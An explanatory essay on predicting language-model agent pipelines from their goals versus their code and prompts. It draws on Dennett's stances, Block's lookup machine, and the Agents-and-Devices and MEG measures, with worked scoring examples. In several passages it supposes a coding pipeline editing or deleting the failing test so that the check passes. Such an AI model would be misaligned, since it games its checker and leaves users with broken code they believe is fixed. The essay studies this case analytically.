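# Predicting language-model agent pipelines: from their goals or from their code and prompts

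## Three ways of predicting a system, and the parts of a language-model pipeline

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) coined the term "intentional stance" for predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs and goals. He set it beside the physical stance, which starts from a system's physical make-up and the laws of physics, and the design stance, which starts from a system's design and assumes that it works as designed.

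A language model is a trained program that turns input text into output text. In a pipeline, ordinary software calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools, checks its work and makes it try again when a check fails. People who use pipelines to repair software say that the tool is trying to get the tests to pass, and also that the code allows it five attempts. Each description lets a listener predict something about the pipeline, but it takes some work to find out which predicts better.

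### The chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asked how a person playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. One way, which Dennett called the design stance, is to follow the program's instructions by hand until they give a reply. The predictor may divide the machine coarsely, into routines that propose strategies and routines that test their consequences, or finely, down to the transistors. Either way, the predictor assumes that each part does its job and ignores what the parts are made of. The prediction holds unless something breaks. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gave the example of an alarm clock. A glance at the outside is enough to tell when it will ring, whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but not if somebody has pumped it full of liquid helium.

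The physical stance is useful for predicting breakdowns, which the other two stances leave out. For example, a chess computer won't reply if it isn't plugged in. In principle, a predictor could also use this stance to trace the energy of each keystroke through the computer's circuits until a reply came out, but in practice there are far too many variables.

Dennett thought that even the designers of the best chess computers of 1971 could no longer predict them by either method. The remaining method, the intentional stance, is to work out the best move, given the rules and the aim of winning, and expect the machine to play it. Like the design stance, it assumes that the machine works as designed, but it also assumes that the design is close enough to optimal for the machine to find the rational move. The prediction can therefore fail if the machine breaks down, if the program has a weakness,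 if the position has no single best move, or if the predictor is a worse player than the machine. Dennett called such predictions "very precarious" but observed that they came true often enough to be useful.

Which stance to take depends on the job. The machine's opponent takes the intentional stance, the engineer who wants to improve the program takes the design stance, and the repairman takes the physical stance. One person can do all three jobs without contradiction. In 1971 Dennett thought the opponent didn't have to settle whether the machine *really* has beliefs, because the predicted move is the same if we call them information stores and goal specifications instead. In a separate argument, made at length in 1981, he explained why successful prediction should entitle anyone to say that the goal is there.

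### The recipe for the intentional stance

The 1981 essay breaks the method into steps:

1. Decide to treat the object as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will do whatever furthers those desires in the light of those beliefs.

The predictor works out which beliefs the system ought to have, and doesn't need to look inside the machine or ask it anything. Dennett's working rule is to credit a system with all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience so far has made available. The predictor therefore credits a chess computer with beliefs about where every piece stands and, depending on its experience, may also credit it with the belief that its opponent can't see four moves ahead. The predictor needs a separate explanation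 to attribute a false belief, such as a lie that the system had good reason to accept.

Dennett attributes desires by a similar rule. For people, he begins with the obvious ones, such as survival, food and freedom from pain, and adds a desire for whatever the person takes to be the best means to them. For the chess computer, the basic desire is checkmate, and winning pieces is a means to it. We start by assuming perfect rationality and assume less as we see mistakes. As Dennett had noted ten years earlier, when a person surprises us, we first suppose that he hadn't heard, or that he wanted something else, and we doubt his reason only later. If we have to make many such corrections, we end up predicting him from his known quirks, which is a return to the design stance.

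The recipe gives a definite answer in many cases, but not all. A typical chess position allows many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are reasonable. An opponent who can't predict the exact move can still rule out most of the legal ones. Similarly, one can be confident that a politician will side with the unions without knowing what sentences he will use. Intentional predictions tend to be coarse, and any comparison with a more exact method has to allow for that.

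### What a pipeline consists of

Suppose a user asks a coding tool to repair a failing test. The test passes "31/12/2025" to a date-parsing function, which should return 31 December 2025. Instead, the function reads 31 as the month and stops with an error.

The tool first calls a language model with the request and an instruction to write a plan. It then calls the model again with the plan, and this time the model can edit files and run commands. When the model reports that it has finished, the tool runs the project's tests. If they pass, the run ends. If one fails, the tool sends the error message back to the planning call, which revises the plan, and the next attempt begins. After five failed attempts, the tool stops.

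| Part | What it does | In the date-parsing case |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Turns input text into output text | Writes the plan, the edits and the commands |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions along with each request | Tells the model to keep its changes small |
| Tools | Carry out operations that the model requests | Open a file, edit a file, run a command |
| Memory | Keeps text and puts it back into later inputs | Holds the plan and the last error message |
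| Control code | Sets the order of the steps and calls the model | Planning, then editing, then testing |
| Checker | Decides whether the task is done | Runs the tests |
| Stop rule | Ends the run | Tests pass, or five attempts have failed |
| Replanning step | Turns a failure into a new plan | Returns the error message to the planning call |

Everything in the table except the model belongs to the *harness*. In *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build*, Seong, Yin and colleagues (2026) write "Agent = Model + Harness" and count as harness all code, configuration and execution logic that is not the model. They include the model's settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. A *pipeline* is a model and its harness running together on a task.

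Other authors divide the harness differently. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent systems, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) write the agent as a pair ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model or models and H is the harness. They divide H into six parts: what the model observes, what enters its input, the control loop, the available actions, the stored state, and verification. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, list eight parts. They separate the sandbox, which limits what commands can reach, from the permission rules, which determine what the model may do inside the sandbox without asking, because a command that wipes the user's project can break the permission rules without escaping the sandbox.

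The word "harness" has other uses that can mislead readers. Programmers have long used "test harness" for the scripts that run a piece of code under controlled conditions, and researchers use "harness" for the software that gives a model benchmark tasks and scores the results. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, distinguishes these from the agent harness by when they act. An evaluation harness measures the work afterwards, whereas an agent harness steers and limits the work while it is happening. Some authors use "scaffold" for the agent harness, or for the part of it that exists before the run starts.

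Gertler and colleagues also exclude from the harness the model's weights (the numbers that training has fixed), its training data, and the environment on which the pipeline works, such as the code under repair. The faulty date parser is therefore part of the environment. The test file is harder to classify. It sits in the user's project, so it belongs to the environment, but the checker's verdict depends on it, and a model that can edit files may be able to edit it too. The line between model and harness is also not perfectly clear, because developers now train models together with particular harnesses, and some of what looks like the model's own habit may come from that joint training.

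A small change to the harness can sometimes change what an agent does. *Building effective agents*, a developer guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an agent that kept making mistakes with file paths after it moved out of the project's main folder. The engineers changed the tool to require full paths, and the mistakes stopped. Gertler and colleagues collect larger differences. On SWE-Bench Mobile, a set of 50 programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness, OpenCode, and 12% in another, Cursor. That is about one task against six, and the two harnesses may not have used the same amount of computing, so the sixfold ratio is unreliable. They also cite a controlled comparison, which is better evidence. With the model and the tasks held fixed, one package of harness changes raised the number of fully solved problems from 43 to 72 out of 169. Predicting what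 Claude will do with a bug therefore requires knowing which harness it is running in.

### Fixed workflows and model-directed loops

Pipelines also differ in what picks the next step. Anthropic calls a system a "workflow" if code written in advance sets the path, and an "agent" if the model directs its own process and use of tools. A workflow might prompt a model for an outline, check the outline against some criteria, and then prompt a model for the document. An agent program might give a model a bug report and a set of tools, then return the result of each command until the model signals that the work is finished.

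A pipeline can repeat steps and still be a workflow rather than an agent. In one workflow on Anthropic's list, a first model call writes an answer and a second criticises it, round after round, but the code sets the order of the calls. A *loop* is any part of a pipeline that repeats (act, observe, check, try again) until a stop rule applies, and either the code or the model may choose the steps within it. Macedo sets a stricter requirement and calls a system an agent harness only if it cycles through reasoning, action and observation during the run. A fixed sequence of model calls does not qualify.

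The date-parsing pipeline, like many real ones, mixes fixed steps with steps the model chooses. Its outer loop is a fixed workflow that plans, edits, tests and returns to planning, at most five times. The editing step contains a second loop, in which the model requests a command, reads the result and requests another, and the code doesn't specify which command comes next.

The three stances apply fairly easily to the pipeline. From the physical stance, one can predict that no attempt will finish if the data centre loses power. From the design stance, one can predict that the tests will run after every round of edits and that the pipeline will never make a sixth attempt. Design-stance predictions based on the written instructions are weaker, because a model may not follow its prompt, whereas the five-attempt limit is set in code that the model's output does not affect.

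To predict the pipeline from the intentional stance, we assume that it is rational, that it believes what the error message and the files it has opened support, and that its goal is to get the test to pass. We then predict that it will find the parser, change the order of day and month, and run the test again. Someone who has never seen the code could make that prediction. A *goal ascription* is the claim that the pipeline has this goal, used as a hypothesis for making predictions.

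If we instead assume that the pipeline's goal is a parser that reads dates correctly, we make the same prediction here. The predictions differ if the parser is hard to fix and the test is easy to change. In that case, only someone who assumes the goal is to make the test pass should expect that the pipeline may edit the test.

Predicting such a pipeline from its goal raises three questions. The first is when the goal predicts better than the code and the prompts. It adds nothing to the limit of five attempts, which is written in the program, but it may help a good deal in predicting which file the model will open. The second is whose goal it is. The model wrote every edit, but the control code sent it back after each failure, and a model called once, without that code, might have stopped at the first failure. The third is what a wrong prediction shows. If the pipeline deletes the test, it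 may have had a different goal from the one ascribed to it, it may have pursued the ascribed goal badly, or no single goal may describe what it does.

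## Dennett's argument from predictive success to goals

In 1971 Dennett used the name "intentional system" for anything whose behaviour people can predict by crediting it with beliefs and desires. He counted a chess computer as one but left open whether it really has such states. In 1981 he went further and argued that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". The 1981 essay became a chapter of his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987), and in 1991 he added a more exact account of what a pattern in behaviour is.

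Dennett wrote mostly about belief, but the argument carries over to goals. It has four steps:

1. Crediting the system with a goal predicts its behaviour reliably and across a wide range of situations.
2. Whether these predictions succeed is an objective fact. They succeed because the behaviour contains a real pattern.
3. Someone who predicts the same behaviour without the goal misses that pattern.
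4. Having a goal is nothing more than being a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that goal.

If all four steps hold, the system has the goal. Only step 4 is about what it is to have a goal, so someone who rejects it can accept the other three and still use goals to make predictions. An engineer who says that a coding tool "wants" the tests to pass, and plans accordingly, needs to accept only step 1.

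### Ascriptions that add nothing

Dennett tested the first step on a lectern. He supposed that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. This prediction never fails, so reliable prediction can't be enough to show that something has beliefs and desires. Dennett answered that everybody already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to fit, so ascribing them added no predictive power.

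A goal ascription is idle when someone who has a description of the system's design would make the same predictions without the ascription. For example, "The pipeline wants to stop after five attempts" is idle because it only repeats the control code.

Dennett's 1971 essay gives a good example of how ascribing a goal can help predict behavior. An experimenter uses food to train a mouse to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose. The mouse may have learned a series of movements, or it may want the food and believe that pressing the bar will produce it. Both hypotheses fit everything that happened in training. If the experimenter then moves the bar an inch further away, a mouse that has only learned movements should jab its nose into empty air, while one that wants the food should take a fifth step. Dennett described this as a thought experiment, but he had no doubt that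 the mouse would take the fifth step.

Dennett's target was the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who hoped to predict behaviour without mentioning beliefs or desires. Dennett argued that Skinner's boxes hid the animal's goal because only one movement could achieve it. Similarly, if a pipeline has only faced bugs with one obvious repair, we can't tell from its record whether it was trying to make the test pass or repeating a familiar kind of edit. To find out, we need a perturbation, a deliberate change like moving the bar.

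The thermostat is a harder case than the lectern because attributing beliefs and desires to it helps us predict what it does. If we say it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer, we correctly predict that it will switch on the boiler. An engineer can make the same prediction from the wiring. Dennett didn't want to conclude that the thermostat has beliefs for the householder but not for the engineer, so he accepted it as the most basic kind of intentional system. He argued, however, that the attributed belief has very little content. The same device would regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if connected to different equipment, so nothing in the thermostat itself makes its "belief" a belief about heat.

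Dennett then imagined improving the thermostat by giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to choose the fuel and check the weather stripping. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do, until in practice only one interpretation of its states fits. He found no point at which the device turns from a mere regulator into something with beliefs.

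Pipelines vary in much the same way. A few lines of code that rerun a command until it succeeds are close to a thermostat, since the same lines would retry a file download or a date parser. If a language model reads each error message before the next attempt, the system responds differently to a missing file than to a misread month. The goal ascribed to this second system has more content because more of its behaviour would change if its surroundings changed.

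### What makes a pattern real

Step 2 is the claim that the ascription has something objective to capture. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett adapted a test from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness. Take a picture made of 900 dots, each black or white, in ten rows of ninety. A sender can always transmit it dot by dot, which takes 900 bits. If every row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, the sender can transmit that much shorter rule instead. If some dots break the rule, the sender adds a list of exceptions. By this test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot record, whether or not anybody has found that description.

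Some arithmetic shows how many errors a real pattern can survive. If each dot has a probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, the most efficient code needs on average about 900 × *H*(*p*) bits for the exceptions, where

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*),

plus a few bits for the rule. If one dot in a hundred is wrong, the exceptions take about 73 bits. If a quarter are wrong, as in two of Dennett's pictures, they take about 730 bits, which still saves something. If half are wrong, they take all 900, and the pattern is gone. Dennett printed one picture with so much noise that nobody could see the stripes, although the program that made it had started with stripes. He thought that an "indiscernible pattern" was close to a contradiction. By the same reasoning, a goal that a developer wrote into the prompt, but that leaves no trace in what the pipeline does,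 isn't a real pattern in its behaviour.

Martínez and a co-author at the University of Barcelona later derived a criterion for real patterns from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one set of data from another. They kept Dennett's link between patterns and compression and aimed for a simpler and clearer formal statement.

By Dennett's test, the same data can contain several real patterns. He imagined two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones assumes simple stripes and looks for odds that allow for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise and allows for only 5% errors, but each prediction takes him much more work. Brown says that his pattern is more real. Jones answers that he is getting just as rich, or richer, because he can make more bets. Dennett saw no reason to call either of them wrong. How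 detailed a pattern we should use depends on how quickly we can spot it, how dangerous errors are and how much effort we can spare.

Dennett extends the point to goals with the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Horton Conway. It is a grid of cells, each on or off, with eight neighbours. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three neighbours on is on, and all other cells are off. This rule is the grid's entire physics and nothing is hidden, so anyone who applies it can predict every future state perfectly.

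Mathematicians have proved that a large enough arrangement of cells in the Game of Life can work as a general-purpose computer, and such a computer can play chess. To predict its next move from the rule, we would have to track trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. If we recognise the arrangement as a chess player, we can work out the best move in our heads and translate it back into cells. This is the only prediction a person could make in time, but it is riskier, because the chess program may be weak or stray cells may drift in and wreck the computer.

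Dennett's chess player in the Game of Life shows that complete knowledge of the rules is useful for prediction only if somebody can work out what they imply. An engineer can often read every line of a pipeline's control code, but the pipeline's goal may still be the better predictor, even for someone who has read it all.

### What the Martian misses

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to this. Suppose Martians arrive who are so good at physics that they can predict the closing Dow Jones average days ahead by calculating the movements of particles. They never think of us as wanting or believing anything, just as an engineer doesn't need to think of a thermostat that way. If beliefs and goals exist only for observers who need them to predict behavior, then perhaps we don't really have any.

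Dennett replied that the Martians would miss a fact about the world, namely that many physically different events are interchangeable. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians predict the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone and the vibrations of his voice. But he could have dialled differently or used other words, or another broker could have placed the order, and the effect on the market would have been the same.

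The reply is persuasive, but it doesn't show that the Martian's predictions are less accurate, since he never loses a bet. He could even calculate the effects of every variation and find that they are alike. But to say what the variations have in common, he would need a category such as "orders for 500 shares", and then he would have started to see the pattern. Step 3 therefore holds as a claim about understanding, but as a claim about accuracy it fails for a predictor with unlimited knowledge and computing power.

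Dennett's second Martian story is more relevant to predictors with limits. A Martian and a human watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She learns that her caller will be home within the hour with the boss, and asks the caller to bring a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but he has to calculate, among other things, how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision, while the human knows nothing about the junction. Her prediction would also hold if the caller took a detour or went to a different wine shop, because the caller would adjust. In the same way, somebody who predicts that a pipeline will get the test to pass doesn't need to know whether it will first search the project for the function's name or open the test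 file.

*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post by a summer research fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk, applies Dennett's argument to AI systems and gives the observer a larger role. In this account, a system stops looking like an agent to somebody who can predict it better from its mechanics, although that person may still use the goal to save time. Dennett's stockbroker example counts against making the goal itself depend on the observer, because the different ways the stockbroker could place an order are interchangeable whether or not anybody notices.

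### A machine that looks up its replies

The hardest test for step 4 is a machine that Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). A typist can produce only finitely many conversations in an hour, so in principle a huge team could write down every hour-long conversation in which one party's replies make sense, perhaps all in the voice of one character, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. The machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge's second sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with the three lines so far, and so on.

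The machine replies sensibly to anything the judge types, and we could predict it well by crediting it with Aunt Bertha's beliefs and desires. Yet Block concluded that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun. He compared it to a chess player who seems brilliant until we learn that he is playing two grandmasters at once and relaying each one's moves to the other. Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

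Block used "intelligence" to mean something like having thought or reason, so his argument isn't directly about goals. But if he is right, a system can fit the intentional pattern perfectly without having a mind, and step 4 is false. His argument doesn't refute the first three steps, because the judge could still predict the machine well by treating it as if it were Aunt Bertha.

One reply, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, is that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Another is that the machine's list would be too large to build. With only ten sensible things to say at each of a hundred turns, the list would need 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Dennett had observed that small additions to what a system must handle can enlarge the system enormously, and that the brain must have some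 compact and general way of avoiding this. If so, wide predictive success is evidence about the inside of any system that somebody could build, because such a system can't be a list of that kind.

Block's argument works even if nobody could build the machine, because he was attacking a definition, and a definition fails if it gives the wrong answer in a merely possible case. Anyone who shares his judgement about the table should reject step 4 as a definition of having a mind, though predictive success may still be good evidence of one.

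Smaller lookup tables are a practical concern for pipelines. If the model has memorised the repair for a well-known bug, it can reproduce the repair without working anything out. Changing the faulty function so that the memorised repair no longer works would show whether the model was recalling the repair or working it out.

### Cheap goals, assumed rationality and new situations

If clams, thermostats and apple trees all have beliefs, it may seem that we can ascribe goals to almost anything. Dennett even gave lightning as an example. An electrician told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best, so one can protect an underground pump by making a better path more obvious. Dennett declined to separate the real cases from the useful metaphors, pointing out that the strategy works at least a little in all of them.

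His treatment of the lectern is hard to reconcile with this. He excluded it because of what the audience already knew, but he wouldn't let an engineer's knowledge exclude the thermostat. The 1991 test gives a better reason to exclude the lectern, because "it stays where it is" is shorter than any story about its beliefs and desires and predicts the same behaviour, whoever is predicting. For most other systems, the objection that goals are too easy to attribute is fair until we name a rival hypothesis that the goal has to outperform. The electrician's assumption that lightning wants to find the best way to ground predicts better than a guess but worse than electrical theory.

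A related problem is that several goals may fit the same behaviour. Dennett borrowed an answer from the computer scientist John McCarthy, who compared interpretation with code-breaking. The longer the coded text, the less likely it is that two unrelated decipherings both make sense. Similarly, a hundred runs of a pipeline on different tasks would rule out many more goals than one run, although Dennett accepted that two interpretations might remain about equally good.

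Dennett accepted another objection, that the method assumes rationality and never discovers it. He was confident that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians to multiply seven by five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. But he thought the same prediction would hold for Martians who could talk to us, so its success doesn't show how mathematicians calculate. For this reason, he called intentional theory "vacuous as psychology" in 1971. A theorist who says that one part of a system reads a message from another part has taken out what Dennett called a loan of intelligence, and still has to describe a mechanism that does the reading without a little reader inside it.

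We often say that the checker tells the model what went wrong. Part of this is easy to explain, since the code copies the test's error message into the model's next input. We would still have to explain how the model's weights turn that message into a sensible edit. Until we can, saying "the model understood the error" can help us predict the next edit but can't explain it.

The assumption of rationality is substantive because it can be false, and the predictions then fail. For animals, Dennett justified it by natural selection, which tends to remove creatures that respond badly to their surroundings. A pipeline needs a different justification. Its developers may have trained the model on similar tasks, and the checker rejects some failures, but neither guarantees that the pipeline will pursue the goal the predictor attributes to it.

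The objection from new situations is more damaging. Many people who work on AI safety fear that a system will behave in the world in ways that nobody saw in testing, because it has the wrong goal. But if having a goal only means that the goal has predicted the system's behaviour so far, it is unclear why the behaviour should continue to fit it. For example, if a pipeline has never had an easier way to pass a test than repairing the code, its record fits both the goal of correct code and the goal of a passing test.

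A defender of Dennett can answer that attributing a goal to a system is a claim about unobserved cases as well as observed ones. Dennett required reliable prediction across a wide range of situations, so an attribution that fails in a new situation was wrong, or at least too broad. This makes the attribution testable but gives us no reason to expect it to pass. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* defends Dennett's view but concedes that understanding the mechanism seems the best way to predict how a system will handle new kinds of input.

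Dennett's own distinction between two patterns shows what is missing. One is the pattern in behaviour that the intentional stance describes. The other is a matching pattern inside the system, with an internal state corresponding to each belief. He thought the evidence for the first was beyond doubt, and treated the second as a plausible hypothesis that might be false. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs could be real only if the inner pattern existed too. Dennett disagreed, because many small processes under pressure towards good design can also produce order, just as birds' wings follow the principles of aerodynamics without representing them.

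A system guided by an internal representation of a goal may look the same in testing as one whose apparent pursuit of the goal is the sum of many habits. We have a reason to expect the first to keep pursuing the goal on an unfamiliar task, but the second may stop where its habits don't apply. Past success therefore supports ascribing a goal to a system in situations like those already seen. Extending the ascription much further takes evidence about the mechanism or tests in the new situations.

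### From a useful prediction to a mind

Crediting a pipeline with the goal of passing the tests may predict what it does, and a record of successful predictions directly supports that claim. The further claim that the pipeline, or the model inside it, has a mind that wants the tests to pass also requires step 4 or something to replace it. The philosopher David Chalmers calls states that meet the predictive standard "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether the system has such a mind.

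Interpretationists accept step 4. They hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald applied this view to language models in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). They began with the opposing view that a model is a cultural technology like a photocopier, which passes on what people have written. They argued that this view can account for new sentences, since these may inherit their meaning from the human text behind them, but has more trouble when a model invents a name for a new thing and uses the name to refer to it.

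A coding tool does something like this when it writes a function, calls it "parse_day_first", a name nobody had used for that function before, and mentions it by that name in its next message. The simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to the function, and Lederman and Mahowald concluded that an interpretationist can accept this explanation. They stressed that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires, and they made no claim about consciousness or intelligence, so their conclusion is weaker than the phrase "language models have minds" may suggest.

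Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein looked for more than predictive success in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), asking whether language models have internal representations and stable dispositions to act. Using interpretability research, which examines what the numbers inside a trained model encode, they argued that models have representations by the standards of several philosophical theories, but they found the evidence on dispositions inconclusive. Pipelines could provide more evidence because they let a model act repeatedly with tools, but the results would depend on the harness as well as the model.

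Block is sceptical of the whole interpretationist method. He thinks no record of behaviour could show that a system is intelligent, since his lookup table could produce the same record. He suggested that intelligence requires a certain richness of information processing, perhaps the use of general principles for solving problems and learning, but he wished he could say more. Goldstein and Levinstein's case for internal representations is the kind of evidence that could answer his objection, because it concerns how a model produces its replies. But even if it shows that a language model is nothing like the table, it doesn't show that the model wants anything.

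## Scoring a goal against a rival predictor

To claim that a goal predicts a pipeline better than something else does, we need a way to score predictions. Dennett's chess player could rule out most of the machine's legal moves but often couldn't name the one it would make, so counting only exact hits would be unfair. The usual solution is to have the forecaster divide a total probability of 1 among the available actions before each step. The forecaster's *log score* for a run is the sum, over all steps, of the logarithm of the probability given to the action that occurred.

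With base-2 logarithms, the score is measured in bits. If there are four possible actions, a forecaster who gives each a probability of 0.25 scores −2 bits per step. One who gives 0.5 to the action that occurs scores −1, and one who gives it 1 scores 0. If one forecaster's total is ten bits higher than another's, the first gave the run about a thousand times the probability that the second did. The forecaster with the higher score could also describe the run in fewer bits, which connects the log score with Dennett's account of real patterns.

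### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, used scores of this kind to choose between two descriptions of a system. A "device" description maps inputs directly to outputs. An "agent" description names something the system is trying to achieve and derives the outputs from that. They gave the two descriptions equal probability at the start and applied Bayes' rule to a record of the system's behaviour:

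P(agent | record) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

Here *A* is the probability of the system's outputs, given its inputs, if the system is an agent, and *D* is the probability of the same outputs, given the same inputs, if it is a device.

They gave three examples. A falling stone follows a parabola, which is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a wish to reach the ground. Dennett's thermostat is a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally simple. The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, only reacts to the current position, but its mechanical description is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

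To get actual probabilities, they moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device forecaster assumes that each move depends only on the previous move and on what is directly in front of the triangle, which makes 24 possible situations. In each situation, he starts by giving the four moves equal probabilities, then updates them during the run. If he has seen a situation *n* times and the triangle moved left in *k* of them, he gives "left" a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 4).

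The agent forecaster considers four possible goals, one for each balloon. For each one, he works out the best moves from every square. He expects the triangle to make one of those moves with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. Because he knows neither the goal nor the error rate ε, he averages over the possible values of both.

The table shows minus the log score in natural logarithms (one natural unit is about 1.44 bits), so the lower number wins.

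| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

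The straight run to the magenta balloon favours the agent description by odds of about 940 to 1. The clumsy trip to the blue balloon favours it even more strongly, because that balloon was hard to reach and simple reactions would rarely lead to it.

On the run where the triangle changed balloons, the forecaster who scores 30.30 allows for changes of goal. A forecaster who assumes a single goal throughout scores 92.14 and loses to the device forecaster. None of the four goals involved walls, so a forecaster whose list included "avoid walls" might have done better on the second run. The probability that a system is an agent therefore depends on which goals the observer thought to include.

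The random run shows a weakness in the method, which can favor one description even when both predict badly. Bayes' rule gives the device description a probability of 92%, but a forecaster who gave each of the four moves a probability of 0.25 would have scored 138.6 (100 times the natural logarithm of 4), better than either description.

Orseau and colleagues also described a general version in which every computer program counts as a device, and longer programs start with lower weights. Some of these programs compute what a rational agent would do and then do it, so the agent description can win by at most the penalty for their extra code. As with Nozick's Martians, the goal loses most of its advantage against a rival with unlimited computing power. Penalizing programs for computing time as well restores the advantage, but may restore too much of it, because the agent forecaster's planning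 time is not counted. They suggested reducing the weight of each goal to compensate.

For pipelines, the most important gap is that the design stance is missing. An engineer has the control code and prompts and can predict far more from them than from a table of reactions to the last move.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compared the goal with blind guessing instead of with a device. They called their measure *maximum-entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. A "policy" is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a "utility function" assigns a number to each outcome according to how well it meets the goal. The measure takes four steps:

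1. Choose the decisions to predict and the utility function *U*.
2. For every average utility that a system could reach, find the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible. These policies cover every level of skill and add no assumptions beyond the goal.
3. Pick the one that best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Subtract the log score of a forecaster who gives every option the same probability.

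In symbols,

MEG(π, *U*) = max E[ Σₜ ( log *q*(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/nₜ) ) ]

where π is the system's actual policy, the maximum is over the policies *q* from step 2, and E is the average over the behaviour that π produces. At step *t*, sₜ is what the system has to go on, aₜ is the action it takes, and nₜ is the number of options it has.

Their simplest example is a mouse that smells cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. For a single choice, the policies in step 2 all make the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and at large β it almost always picks the better side. The best fit is β = ln 2, which gives the side with the cheese a probability of exactly 0.8. That forecast has an average log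 score of −0.50 in natural units, and an even guess has −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, or one bit, the maximum for a choice between two options.

Subtracting the even guess gives a system that acts at random a score of 0. No system scores lower, because the even guess is itself one of the policies in step 2. The maximum is the sum of log nₜ over the steps, so longer tasks with more options can provide more evidence. Multiplying all the utilities by the same number doesn't change the score, because β adjusts. But β can also be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets 0.69 too. MacDermott and colleagues pointed out that anyone who dislikes this can reverse the sign for systems that do worse than chance.

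They tested the measure on a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where the system had to get from one top corner to the other without falling off a cliff in between. As they made its moves more random, its MEG fell towards zero. They then enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, using the best policy each time. MEG for the real goal fell again, because success on an easier task is weaker evidence that the system was pursuing that goal.

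If we don't know the goal, we can search a class of utility functions and keep the one with the highest MEG. MacDermott and colleagues warned that the result then depends heavily on which variables those functions score. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. They concluded that it wouldn't be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. For a pipeline, we'd do better to use functions that score something its text affects, such as the state of the project or the test results.

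They also proved that the measure doesn't always distinguish a means from an end. If a pipeline can affect a customer's invoices only through the code that prints them, its MEG with respect to the code's state is at least as high as its MEG with respect to the invoices.

### Ten steps against a habit

A forecast that gives every action the same probability is an easy rival to beat. Suppose a pipeline takes ten steps, and at each one it opens a file, edits a file, searches the project or runs the tests. One forecaster relies on the goal of getting the tests to pass. At each step he gives probability 0.7 to the best action for that goal and 0.1 to each of the others. Another forecaster has studied past runs. He gives 0.8 to the action the pipeline usually takes at that point and divides the remaining 0.2 equally among the others.

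In an ordinary run the best action is also the usual one, and the pipeline takes it 8 times out of 10. The scores in bits are:

- Goal: 8 × log₂ 0.7 + 2 × log₂ 0.1 = −10.8
- Habit: 8 × log₂ 0.8 + 2 × log₂ 0.067 = −10.4
- Even guess: 10 × log₂ 0.25 = −20

Forecasting from the goal scores more than nine bits above the even guess, but forecasting from the habit scores slightly higher. MEG wouldn't reveal this problem. It fits the level of skill to the run, so it would raise the goal forecaster's 0.7 to 0.8 and score the goal at 9.6 bits above guessing, the same as the habit.

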